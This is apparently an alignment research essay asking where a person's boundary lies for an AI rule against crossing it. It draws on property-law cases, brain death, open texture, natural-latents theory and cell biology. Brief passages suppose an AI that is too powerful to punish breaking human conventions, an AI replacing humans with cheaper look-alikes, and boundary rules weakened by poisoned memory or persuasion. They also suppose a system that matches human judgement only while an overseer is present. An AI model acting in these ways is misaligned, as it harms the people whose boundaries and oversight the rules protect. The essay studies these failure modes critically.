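The location of a boundary can be more or less conventional. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a convention is by how likely it was to emerge, and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. By that measure, the skin is probably one of the least arbitrary places to put a person's boundary, since anyone can see and feel it.

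The limited view still has an ugly consequence. Slave-holding societies had settled practices that put enslaved people's bodies at their owners' command, so if practice alone fixes where boundaries lie, enslaved people had no boundary for their owners to cross. A conventionalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the practice exists to protect an interest, such as not being used by others, and can protect it badly. The boundary is then conventional, but the interest it protects is less so, or not conventional at all.

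### Three lines that people have moved

The best evidence for the conventional view is that people have already repaired rules of this kind after the world, or their description of it, changed. Before there were aircraft, the common law held that whoever owned a piece of land owned everything above it, out to the edge of the universe. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a family who raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, military aircraft came in over the farm at 83 feet, which was only 67 feet above the roof of the house. About 150 chickens died, many because they flew into the walls in fright. The family lost sleep and gave up the business.

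Under the old doctrine, every aircraft over private land was clearly trespassing, including airliners at cruising height. The Court dropped the doctrine because it would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits. But the Court also reasoned that owners who had no control over the air just above their land could not build, plant trees or even put up fences. It therefore held that flights low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the use of the land took part of the property, even if the planes never touched the ground, and that the government owed compensation. The Court continued to protect the owner's interest in using and enjoying the land, but it limited the owner's airspace to the "immediate reaches" above the ground and declined to say how high those reaches go.

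*Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co*, decided by the Supreme Court of Oregon in 1959, comes closer to a change of description than *Causby*, which was about a new thing in the world. An aluminium plant was releasing about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, as gases and as particles too small to see. Some of the fluorides settled on the Martins' land, poisoned their cattle and made the land unfit for grazing. The trial court awarded the Martins $91,500. The company argued that the pollution was at most a nuisance, which interferes with the use of land, and that trespass requires something to break in and enter. Much of the award depended on this distinction, because the Martins could claim for six years of trespass but only two of nuisance.

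The judges saw no good reason to make trespass depend on the size of the intruding object. Courts had already found trespass in falling shotgun pellets, soot and drops of molten lead, and even in blasts that shook a neighbour's house, though a blast reaches the house only as molecules pushing one another. The judges cited E = mc² as a reason to rethink what counts as a "thing", and proposed looking at an object's force or energy rather than its size.

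This new description alone would have made almost everything a trespass, since light is energy too. The phone whose radio waves pass through everyone in the room raises the same problem. The court solved it by returning to the interest that trespass law protects, which is exclusive possession. A grain of sand or a candle beam is too slight to count. In an earlier case, floodlights had spoiled the picture at a drive-in cinema, and the court explained that decision as a choice not to protect that use of land against that kind of light. Physics had widened the class of things that could cross the boundary, but the court relied on people's sense of ownership to decide which crossings mattered. It called this sense "a feeling" and thought it was probably the most important part of the interest. *Ream v. Keen*, a later Oregon case, quotes another decision that applies the same approach to invisible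 airborne particles.

Both judgments are about land, so they are weaker evidence about bodies. The redefinition of death is closer to the boundary rule. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat permanent loss of brain function as death. Around 1980, American lawyers and doctors drew up a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Most American states have adopted it in some form.

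The new line between life and death works in most hospitals, but people still dispute it. Some patients who meet the usual tests for brain death still release hormones that the brain controls, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of all brain function. New Jersey lets people refuse the brain criterion on religious grounds. In 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law treated her as alive until 2018. An attempt to revise the model law stalled in 2023.

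In the land cases, the judges could name the interest they were preserving. With death, people disagree about what that interest is. Some think death is the end of the body's working as a whole, and others think it is the permanent loss of the person's mind. They therefore can't use the interest to settle where the new line should go. A person's boundary may turn out to raise the same problem.

### Cases the practice has never met

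People made all of these repairs by arguing and deciding. A machine that has learned only where people used to draw the boundary has no means of revising it, which is the main objection to relying on a learned convention.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the underlying problem in 1945 and called it open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. One of their examples is "mother". The same woman used to produce the egg and carry the child, and she usually reared it too. Now three different women can fill these roles, and the older use of the word doesn't determine which of them is the real mother. Open texture differs from vagueness because people can make a vague word like "tall" precise by agreeing on a height,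 but they can't decide how a word applies to a kind of case they haven't noticed yet.

Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold", which they take to refer to a real kind that science can investigate. If the term "a person's boundary" is like "gold", better science will settle the new cases, as supporters of the objective view hope. If it is like "mother", people will have to decide those cases themselves, by extending the old word or coining new ones such as "gestational mother".

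Ben-Yami (2025) complains that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The difference matters for a learning system because more data may reveal an answer that nobody knows yet, but more data about past usage won't settle a question that past usage left open.

Hart applied open texture to rules. He imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how he does it. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat afterwards, and he manages because he knows what sorts of things adults care about. A system that learns the boundary rule from labelled cases also has to work out which features of the cases matter.

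Written rules can also fail to settle a case. In Hart's best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart argues that the rule-makers can't have settled this in advance, because they didn't know the case would come up and had never decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure. The second reason is a bigger problem for machine learning, because even a perfect record of the rule-makers' minds would not contain a decision they had never made.

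Hart also says that officials who ignore this and apply a rule's old meaning mechanically are freezing the meaning and settling questions "in the dark". The old airspace doctrine shows how bad the results can be. A system trained on land law from before the aeroplane would have given a confident answer about airliners that the Supreme Court thought absurd.

Lon Fuller disagreed with Hart and thought that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), he asks whether a rule banning vehicles from a park would stop a group of patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller's position as the claim that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That may go too far, but an AI system that didn't know why the park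 bans vehicles would be poorly equipped to judge whether the ban covers the truck.

### Learning how to extend the rule

The natural reply is that a machine can learn how people extend their rules as well as where they have drawn lines so far. Judicial opinions contain reasons, unlike bare labels, so a system could learn from *Causby* and *Martin* to identify what interest a rule protects and whether a new kind of event damages it. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models have already learned much of this background. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and a language model can already tell which of the two probably belongs to somebody.

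There is some experimental support. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats rules as stored agreements, which a system can reopen by working out what the people affected would agree to now. Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 dilemmas, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. In the other half, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation got almost everything right, but had to write much more.

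The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using simulated negotiation, so the high scores are less surprising than they look. The harder cases also conflict with the boundary rule, which depends on whether the person has actually given permission, because they reward a model for deciding that the person would have given it. That may be harmless with a shared file, but with a needle it would replace the person's consent with a machine's guess about it.

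Even someone who had completely mastered the practice would not always reach a single answer. Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Causby* because he thought the noise and glare were at most ordinary torts, and that Congress should adjust landowners' rights as aviation grew. Black knew the law as well as the majority did, and a system trained on all the earlier cases could have written either opinion. The majority's view became law because the majority had the authority to decide, and a machine doesn't gain that authority by predicting judges well.

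### A party that doesn't need the others

David Hume illustrated convention with two men in a rowing boat. They row in time without having promised to, because neither gets anywhere unless the other rows too. If one of them fits a motor, he no longer has a reason to keep time with the other.

An AI system that no longer needed human cooperation would be in the position of the man with the motor. Lewis's first two conditions might hold for a while, with the system still following the rule and people still expecting it to. The third would probably fail, because the system and the people would no longer rank the outcomes alike. The fourth would fail because a system surrounded by people who respect boundaries might do best by being the only one to break the rule. The fifth would fail for the same reason, whichever alternative rule the others followed.

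Lewis expected people to reproach, distrust or punish anyone who broke a convention, but this has little effect on a party that doesn't need their trust and is too strong to punish. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post that builds on Critch's work, relies instead on people leaving. When a poker table tolerates players who use tricks to get information out of others, the honest players move to another table, and over time the honest tables win out. This works only if there is another table to go to, and people couldn't leave a system that ran all the hospitals and banks.

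Agreements have a similar weakness. Levine and colleagues measure each party's gain from an agreement against what it could get without one, and they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of these gains. Suppose a person and a machine have ten units to divide. If neither gets anything without a deal, each receives five. If the machine could take nine without a deal, it receives nine and a half and the person receives half a unit. Levine and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their system works out what people would agree to among themselves and doesn't bargain on its own behalf.

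So a convention can still determine where the boundary lies for a system that has no stake in it, and the system can be wrong about the boundary just as a tourist can be wrong about local property law. But Lewis's explanation of why people follow conventions would not apply to that system, so its designers would have to give it some other reason to comply.

### Frozen and living conventions

A frozen convention is the line as people drew it on a particular date, while a living convention is whatever line they draw now, together with their ways of changing it. The two differ most after an ontology shift. If a system only redescribes a needle and an arm in molecules, both conventions forbid the same injection, as long as the system can still find the arm and the person's refusal in its new description. With a brain implant, the frozen convention either doesn't cover the case or covers it by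 accident. The living convention covers it once people have decided where the line goes, which can take a long time. Private planes had been crossing the Causbys' land since 1934 when the Court ruled in 1946, and a fast system could act a great many times in twelve years.

Several recent proposals for AI favour living conventions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, want systems to adapt continually and to follow the norms of particular communities. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when systems adapt too slowly. In it, each person has an AI assistant that estimates that person's values. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person's values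 move towards the estimate with strength α, and towards whatever values suit current conditions with strength w.

Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed v, and ignore random variation and differences between people. The equations then imply that people lag behind conditions by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without assistants, the lag would be v/w. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the lag with assistants is eleven times as large, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero, the frozen case. People in the model may not notice the lag, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date. However, the model assumes that some set of values suits each moment best, which is doubtful for boundaries.

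A living convention has the opposite weakness, because others can manipulate it. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by imagining changes to an actor's memory. If every remembered "hello" became "duck duck duck", the actor would start greeting people that way. A boundary rule that worked like this would weaken if someone filled the system's memory with examples of people walking into each other's homes. Human groups can be swayed in a similar way. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25 per cent, a share that AI agents could easily reach in an online community. Talking to people does not cross their boundaries, so a system could persuade them to adopt a looser rule without breaking the old one.

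## The view that a boundary is what capable learners converge on

On the learnability view, a person's boundary is like temperature. Temperature isn't one of the basic quantities of physics, since a complete list of every molecule's position and speed would make it redundant. But anyone who has to predict what a gas will do without such a list ends up with something like temperature, and persuasion can't change it the way it can change a convention. Similarly, a boundary doesn't need a special place in the causal structure of the world, and people don't need to have agreed on it. It only has to be the boundary that any capable learner of the same environment would find.

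To decide where a boundary lies, a designer who holds the objective view would measure how well a proposed boundary seals, and a conventionalist would ask what people do. A designer who holds the learnability view would train several very different systems on the same world and see whether they all find the same boundary. The learnability view handles slavery better than the conventionalist view does. A slave-holding society may recognize no boundary around an enslaved person, but a learner that had to predict what that person would do or feel would still need to distinguish the person from the owner.

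### Alice, Bob and a gas

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a precise version of this idea for two learners, Alice and Bob. Both observe the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, and their models agree on the probability of every combination of values. But each learner explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, and Alice's may be completely different from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that, whatever latent Bob has chosen, hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

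The answer depends on two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent Λ mediates if it explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ then gives no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if X₁ alone is enough to work it out, and so is X₂ alone. If H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X, then

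H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where ε is zero in the exact case. A natural latent meets both conditions. Bob's latent only has to mediate.

Temperature is the standard example. In a tank of gas that has reached an even heat, a careful measurement of either of two small chunks at opposite ends gives the temperature of both, so temperature is redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the other beyond that temperature, so temperature also mediates.

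The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two chunks, X₁ and X₂, and Alice can read hers from either chunk. If hers could still take two values once Bob's was fixed, X₁ and X₂ would both differ between those values, and so they would still vary together. But Bob's latent already accounts for everything that makes them vary together, so hers can take only one value. If Bob's description of the gas explains why the two chunks match, it therefore contains the temperature, even if it uses terms no human has used.

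Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can compute it from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to compute her latent from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of a thousand. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, and guessing one batch's majority from the other leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The coin's bias must therefore determine the majority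 to within about 0.12 bits.

All of this concerns translation, which is weaker than convergence. Alice's concept is contained in Bob's, but Bob may never represent it separately. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents, though they offer intuition for this and not a theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two observations are related, which suits a system with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either observation alone, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings, and that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations.

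### Whose cell is this?

Human bodies offer an example, though Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss them. A doctor takes a skin sample and a liver sample from one randomly chosen person. A laboratory can read the genome from either sample, and the genome explains most of what the two have in common. Identifying one person among about eight billion takes about 33 bits, and either sample supplies nearly all of them. The answer to "Whose body is this cell from?" is therefore close to a natural latent. An AI that described people entirely in molecules would still have that answer somewhere in its model, provided it could explain why the samples match. It could then draw a person's boundary around all the cells with the same answer.

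The genome doesn't explain everything the samples share. Heavy drinking, for example, damages the liver and may leave slight traces in the skin. A latent that left out the drinking wouldn't fully mediate, and one that included it wouldn't be fully redundant, because nobody can read a person's drinking exactly from their skin. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), most pairs of variables have no single thing that they share, only a smaller quantity that either variable reveals on its own and a larger one that explains their whole connection. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. So two capable learners could settle at different points between these two quantities. One might identify a body by its genome alone, and the other by its genome and its history.

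The theory also has a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent for cases where nobody can read the latent exactly. For example, the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether the person in front of it has goose pimples, but neither is enough to work out the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one that people can read almost exactly, such as whether the room is warm or cold. The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* contained a step that they couldn't repair, and they posted a new proof in August 2026. The result matters for boundaries because most everyday concepts are more like the bathroom's temperature, which can't be read exactly from its effects, than like the example of the tank of gas.

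Even where the genome is easy to read, it often puts the boundary in the wrong place:

| Case | Where the genome puts the boundary | Where the rule needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A transplanted kidney | Around the donor | Around the recipient |
| A chimera, who grew from two fused embryos | Around two people | Around one person |
| Identical twins | Around both twins together | Around each twin |
| Gut bacteria | Outside the person | Probably inside, since killing them can make the person ill |
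| An upload | Nowhere, because it has no cells | Somewhere, if uploads count as people |

A system that relied on the genome would ask the donor for permission before operating on the recipient's new kidney.

The theorem gives little protection against such mistakes because its errors are averages and these cases are rare. Suppose one liver sample in a thousand comes from a donated organ. One learner's latent is the person whose body the samples came from, and another's is the person whose genome the liver carries. Someone who knows whose genome it is can nearly always say whose body it came from. The remaining uncertainty is 0.033 bits for the donated organs (a thousandth of 33 bits) plus 0.011 bits for not knowing which organs those are. The total, 0.044 bits, is less than the redundancy error in the coin example. By the theorem's measure, the two learners have practically the same concept,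 but they disagree about every donated liver.

A different choice of observations would give a different latent. If X₁ is a person on Monday and X₂ is the same person on Friday, the two share memories and habits as well as a genome. Wentworth and Lorell expect to find a natural latent wherever one part of a system stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed up, which is a fair description of a person over a week. This latent would handle the kidney better, and it might even fit an upload. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and it applies equally well whether they divide it by tissue or by day. A concept can therefore translate almost perfectly and still be the wrong one for the rule, so someone has to choose which of the translatable concepts the rule is about.

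### What happens to the guarantee after a shift

The theorem works best when only the description changes. X₁ and X₂ don't have to be everything the learners observe, so Bob may have an electron microscope and see thousands of things that Alice can't. The guarantee still holds if they make the same predictions about what they both observe and Bob's latent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. De Blanc had to search for a map between the old corridor and the new one. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but doesn't provide it.

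Exact agreement is a demanding condition, because a more capable system will often predict the shared observations better than people can. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell had already shown that near agreement may not be enough. In their example, a channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output matches the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰), so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. Alice's is the whole message, because she can read it at both ends of the channel. Bob's is empty, because for him the two ends have no connection to explain.

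A commenter wondered whether this is a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can properly change how researchers divide up the brain. That seems right for prediction, but it is more worrying for a prohibition, because 50 bits, about as much information as a short sentence carries, could be enough to remove the concept the rule depends on.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to construct each latent by redrawing every observation at random, conditional on the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values of the latent to expect, but they nearly agree about what each value implies for the channel. The general version of this result has an error bound that grows with the number of variables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre.

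New kinds of thing are harder, because they change the world that both learners are trying to predict. At present, examining either a person's memories or their body closely enough would identify the person, so "which person" is close to a natural latent over the pair. If people could copy minds and run them on any machine, memories would reveal little about the hardware, and the latent over that pair would contain almost no information. In this example, which again is not Wentworth and Lorell's, the old concept stops fitting because the world has lost the pattern behind it, not because anyone has mistranslated it.

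Some concepts carry over to new things. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) gives the example of redness. A learner that already has a latent for redness and then encounters ink for the first time should be able to apply that latent to a mixture of red cars and red ink without recomputing it. Similarly, a concept of a boundary learned from people, dogs and beetles might extend to an unfamiliar animal. It would help less with an upload, which lacks most of what people, dogs and beetles have in common.

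### Concepts that depend on the thinker

The learnability view assumes that very different minds would also find the concept of a person's boundary. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes this claim about most human concepts. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent sceptic, who wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts were probably vastly alien to ours. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that this one belief accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI.

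Wentworth thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, and that a 99 per cent chance of doom is a reasonable estimate if he is. In that case, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. A boundary rule would fail in the same way, because the AI could scrupulously respect the boundaries of the replacements.

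Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more moderate than his earlier statement. He expects an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose limits depend on the thinker's own internals. One of his examples is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and an AI with nothing like effort may have no such notion. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too, and that most people don't notice because they project the limits of their concepts onto the world.

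The boundary rule probably contains some concepts that capable learners would converge on and some that they might not. "Skin" looks about as likely as "electron" to be one they converge on. But people also judge which crossings matter partly by how the crossings feel. A stranger's hand on someone's knee is usually much more serious than the same hand on an elbow. The physical difference is small, and a mind that had never had a body might see no reason to distinguish the two.

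A reader asked for examples of concepts that aren't reflective, and one reply gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Another commenter disagreed about marriage. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while someone else would say they had. The answer depends on how much weight the speaker gives to religion, law and tradition.

The commenter is right that marriage depends on what is in people's heads, but not necessarily on what is in the learner's. An AI with no wish to marry could still predict what the priest and the registrar would say and who would inherit the house. Wentworth later gave Yudkowsky a similar answer in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any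 mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident of this.

A system can learn a convention accurately, as a fact about people, without following it. A good pickpocket knows where someone else's pocket begins and how light a touch the owner won't notice. Wentworth has the same reservation. He thinks designers might be able to use such concepts for alignment, as long as they don't expect the AI to care about them automatically.

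Another commenter doubts that human concepts are simply facts for an AI to discover. A thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of keeping the right temperature at its sensor, in the room or in the whole world. The commenter says that we are like the thermostat to a superintelligent AI. Similarly, nearly everything people now do about boundaries fits both a rule that protects bodies and a rule that protects minds.

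Wentworth also describes an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It simulates people as part of this model but never uses the concept of a person in its reasoning. A commenter thought that the AI could easily translate when it needed to, just as physicists can still answer mechanics questions without relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why it would bother when it could just work out which sounds from its loudspeaker would lead to the result it wanted.

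This AI comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. If it predicts the shared observations as people do, and its simulation explains how those observations are connected, then any natural latent that people use is a function of the AI's variables. But the theorem doesn't limit how long or complicated that function can be. In Wentworth's pessimistic scenario, a faithful translation of a human concept may be too long to fit in the system.

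A further comment explains why this might go unnoticed. While a human overseer is present, the system can succeed by predicting what a real person will approve. When no overseer is present, "would a human accept this?" has to refer to something inside the system, which may have matched human judgement only while a human was there. The boundary rule often applies to someone who can't answer, such as an unconscious patient, and then the system has to rely on its own idea of what the person would permit.

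### Agreeing about coercion without agreeing whom to count

Dalrymple, whose safety plan required boundaries to survive changes of ontology, has since applied the idea of natural abstraction to ethics. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with Vals, he says he learned the idea from Wentworth. He expects independent minds to discover non-coercion and broadly agree on it. But he doubts that they would all agree on "one man, one vote", or even "one human, one vote", because identifying individuals is difficult in general.

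His argument for agreement on non-coercion starts from the idea that ethical ways of living are the ones the largest possible coalition of minds would favour. The coalition includes minds in other possible worlds that can reason about each other but never make contact. Such minds can't invade each other, so they can agree only on something that benefits everyone. A commenter called the theory a promissory note and asked whether "largest coalition" has a robust definition. The argument also seems weakest for a powerful AI and the people around it, which is the case where the boundary rule most needs it. They can reach each other, and the AI may be in the position of Hume's rower with the motor.

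Dalrymple thinks it is crucial that language models process human literature before they start to optimize for goals, so his optimism about current systems doesn't depend on their discovering boundaries independently. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained from scratch, is his example of a cold and amoral optimizer. But if language models learned to respect boundaries from human books, their agreement with us is poor evidence that any capable learner would find the same boundaries. He also distinguishes between a system that has learned a natural abstraction, one that acts on it by default, and one that acts on it even when someone tries to make it do otherwise.

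Dalrymple's doubt about counting individuals is easier to accept, and it creates a problem for a rule against coercion, which has to protect somebody in particular. He considers individuals with no overlap an important approximation for many purposes, but he thinks value and meaning come from the overlap. He would also like people to see AI agents as having experiences that matter morally while they are running, without treating them as lasting individuals who need rights. Suppose three AI agents share part of their working memory, much like an arrangement he recommends for training. If one deletes something from the shared part, it may have coerced the other two, or it may only have changed its mind.

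## Cells and molecules: does the boundary survive a finer description?

Individuals can overlap in biology as well as in software. A system that described a human body cell by cell, rather than as one thing with one surface, would find cells arriving, cells dying and cells that came from another person. Only the description would have changed, so the earlier judgments about needles and arms could still be used as a check.

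### What a body contains

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria. This ratio of 1.3 bacteria to each human cell is uncertain by about a quarter, but it replaces an old claim of ten to one. The bacteria weigh about 0.2 kilograms in total. A system that counted cells would therefore conclude that more than half of this man is bacteria, while one that weighed them would conclude that 0.3 per cent of him is.

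Red blood cells make up 84 per cent of the human cells in a body, and neither they nor platelets have a nucleus to hold a genome. A system that drew a person's boundary around all the cells with that person's genome would therefore leave out nearly nine human cells in ten. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) reports about 7 trillion cells with nuclei instead of 3 trillion, but on those figures the system would still leave out four in five.

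Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, calculated that the body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, so in about 80 to 90 days it makes as many cells as it contains. Most of these are small blood cells, so replacing the body's total cell mass takes longer, about a year and a half according to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021). The lining of the gut renews itself every few days, while some cells in the brain and heart last for life.

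Membranes are no more permanent. Friston treated the cell membrane as the standard example of a Markov blanket and contrasted it with a candle flame, whose particles are always changing. The philosopher Kathryn Nave replies in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* that a cell is much more like the flame. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole outer membrane in about four to ten minutes as it crawls. If a blanket consists of particular molecules, it disappears long before the organism does. The blanket could instead be a pattern that different molecules fill in turn, but then someone has to identify the pattern before measuring anything, and Nave doubts that the blanket adds much after that.

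Some of the cells in a human body come from other people. During pregnancy, cells pass between mother and child in both directions, and they can survive for decades. *Identifying Key Questions and Challenges in Microchimerism Biology* (Chua, Quilang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these cells can settle in almost any tissue and even become neurons. They often make up about one in a million cells. At that rate, a body with 3 to 7 trillion nucleated cells would contain 3 to 7 million of them.

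*Microchimerism and pregnancy complications with placental dysfunction* cites a finding of cells with a Y chromosome, presumably from a son, in a woman's blood 27 years after she gave birth. A mother's cells can also persist in her child. *Do maternal cells trigger or perpetuate autoimmune diseases in children?* describes tests that found maternal cells in the blood of 22 per cent of healthy women and girls aged 13 to 62. If the boundary followed the genome, a mother's cells would still belong to her while they lived in her child's body, so using a drug that killed them would require her permission.

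### One body at two grains

A toy body, which doesn't come from any of these sources, shows what a finer description does to Critch's measure of infiltration. The body has 1,001 cells, and each cell is a random bit, 0 or 1. Each cell also has its own random bit outside. At every step, a cell keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise copies its outside bit directly. The body has no senses or limbs, so infiltration is simply

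I(V′ ; E | V) = H(V′ | V) − H(V′ | V, E),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is the uncertainty about the next inside state for someone who knows the present inside, minus the uncertainty for someone who also knows the outside.

Take a single cell. It copies one time in ten, and the copied bit differs from its own half the time, so it changes with probability 0.05. The uncertainty for someone who knows only the cell's present value is therefore h(0.05), or about 0.286 bits, where h is the binary entropy:

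h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Someone who also knows the outside bit can predict the cell better. Half the time the two bits match, so the cell can't change and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time the cell changes with probability 0.1, which leaves h(0.1), or 0.469 bits, of uncertainty. The average is about 0.235 bits. Infiltration is the reduction in uncertainty from knowing the outside bit, h(0.05) − h(0.1)/2, or about 0.052 bits per cell. Because the cells are independent, infiltration for the whole body is about 52 bits at each step.

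Now suppose a system describes the same body with only two variables, the majority value inside and the majority value outside. With this many cells, the totals are close to normally distributed. The inside total has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, and the outside total has a correlation of 0.1 with it. The standard formula for normal variables then gives the probability that the inside majority stays the same:

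1/2 + (arcsin 0.9 ± arcsin 0.1)/π.

The probability is 88.8 per cent if the outside majority agrees with the inside one (the plus sign) and 82.5 per cent if it disagrees. For someone who doesn't know the outside majority, it is 85.6 per cent. Learning the outside majority reduces the uncertainty from 0.5935 bits to an average of 0.5875, so infiltration is about 0.006 bits.

The same world and the same definition therefore give an open boundary in the fine description and an almost closed one in the coarse description. Some of the gap is due to size, because the coarse description tracks only one bit and so can't leak 52. But the leak also falls as a share of the bits each description tracks, from 5.2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The coarse description registers only the net effect of a thousand small leaks, and only when that effect changes its one bit. For a system that tracked the exact number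 of 1s inside and outside, the leak would be about 0.039 bits.

The low figure depends on the outside bits being random, so it doesn't mean the body is safe. If an attacker set all the outside bits to the value held by the minority inside, about 50 cells would switch at the next step, and the majority would flip more than 99% of the time.

A coarse description can also exaggerate a leak. Suppose a system's model of a patient leaves out body temperature. The thermometer beside the bed is part of the environment, and its reading helps the system predict that the patient will soon shiver. The system would count this predictive link as infiltration, though the thermometer has no effect on the patient.

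### Whether biology picks out a grain

On the objective view, we have to decide which of these figures describes the person's real boundary. Critch defines W as the complete state of the world, which favours the finest grain, but at that grain a person is very open. Kirchhoff, Parr and Palacios (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, suggest that the boundaries at both levels may be real, because cells with their own blankets can assemble into a larger system that also has one.

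A rule could then protect boundaries at several levels, as a summary of Dalrymple's plan in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* proposes. The rule would still need a way to combine the levels. If a crossing at any level counts, the toy body's boundary is crossed at every step, even when nobody does anything to the body. If a crossing counts only when it occurs at every level, a machine could overwrite all the cells in the minority, nearly half the body, without breaking the rule.

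The philosopher of biology Thomas Pradeu thinks immunology can identify an organism without relying on how it looks. In *What is An Organism?* (2010), he defines an organism as a set of parts that interact strongly with their neighbours and that one immune system keeps in check throughout the body. Immune cells constantly test the molecules on everything they meet. If they react moderately to something, it stays, and if they react strongly, they may destroy it. Pradeu holds that an abrupt change in those molecules causes a strong reaction, whether or not their source is foreign.

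This gives a principled reason to prefer the level of the whole body. Single cells and tissues have immune defences too, but the body coordinates them. The criterion can also identify the organism when appearances don't make it clear. *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt, forms colonies of small animals that share blood vessels. When two colonies meet, they fuse or reject each other as wholes, so for Pradeu the colony is the organism.

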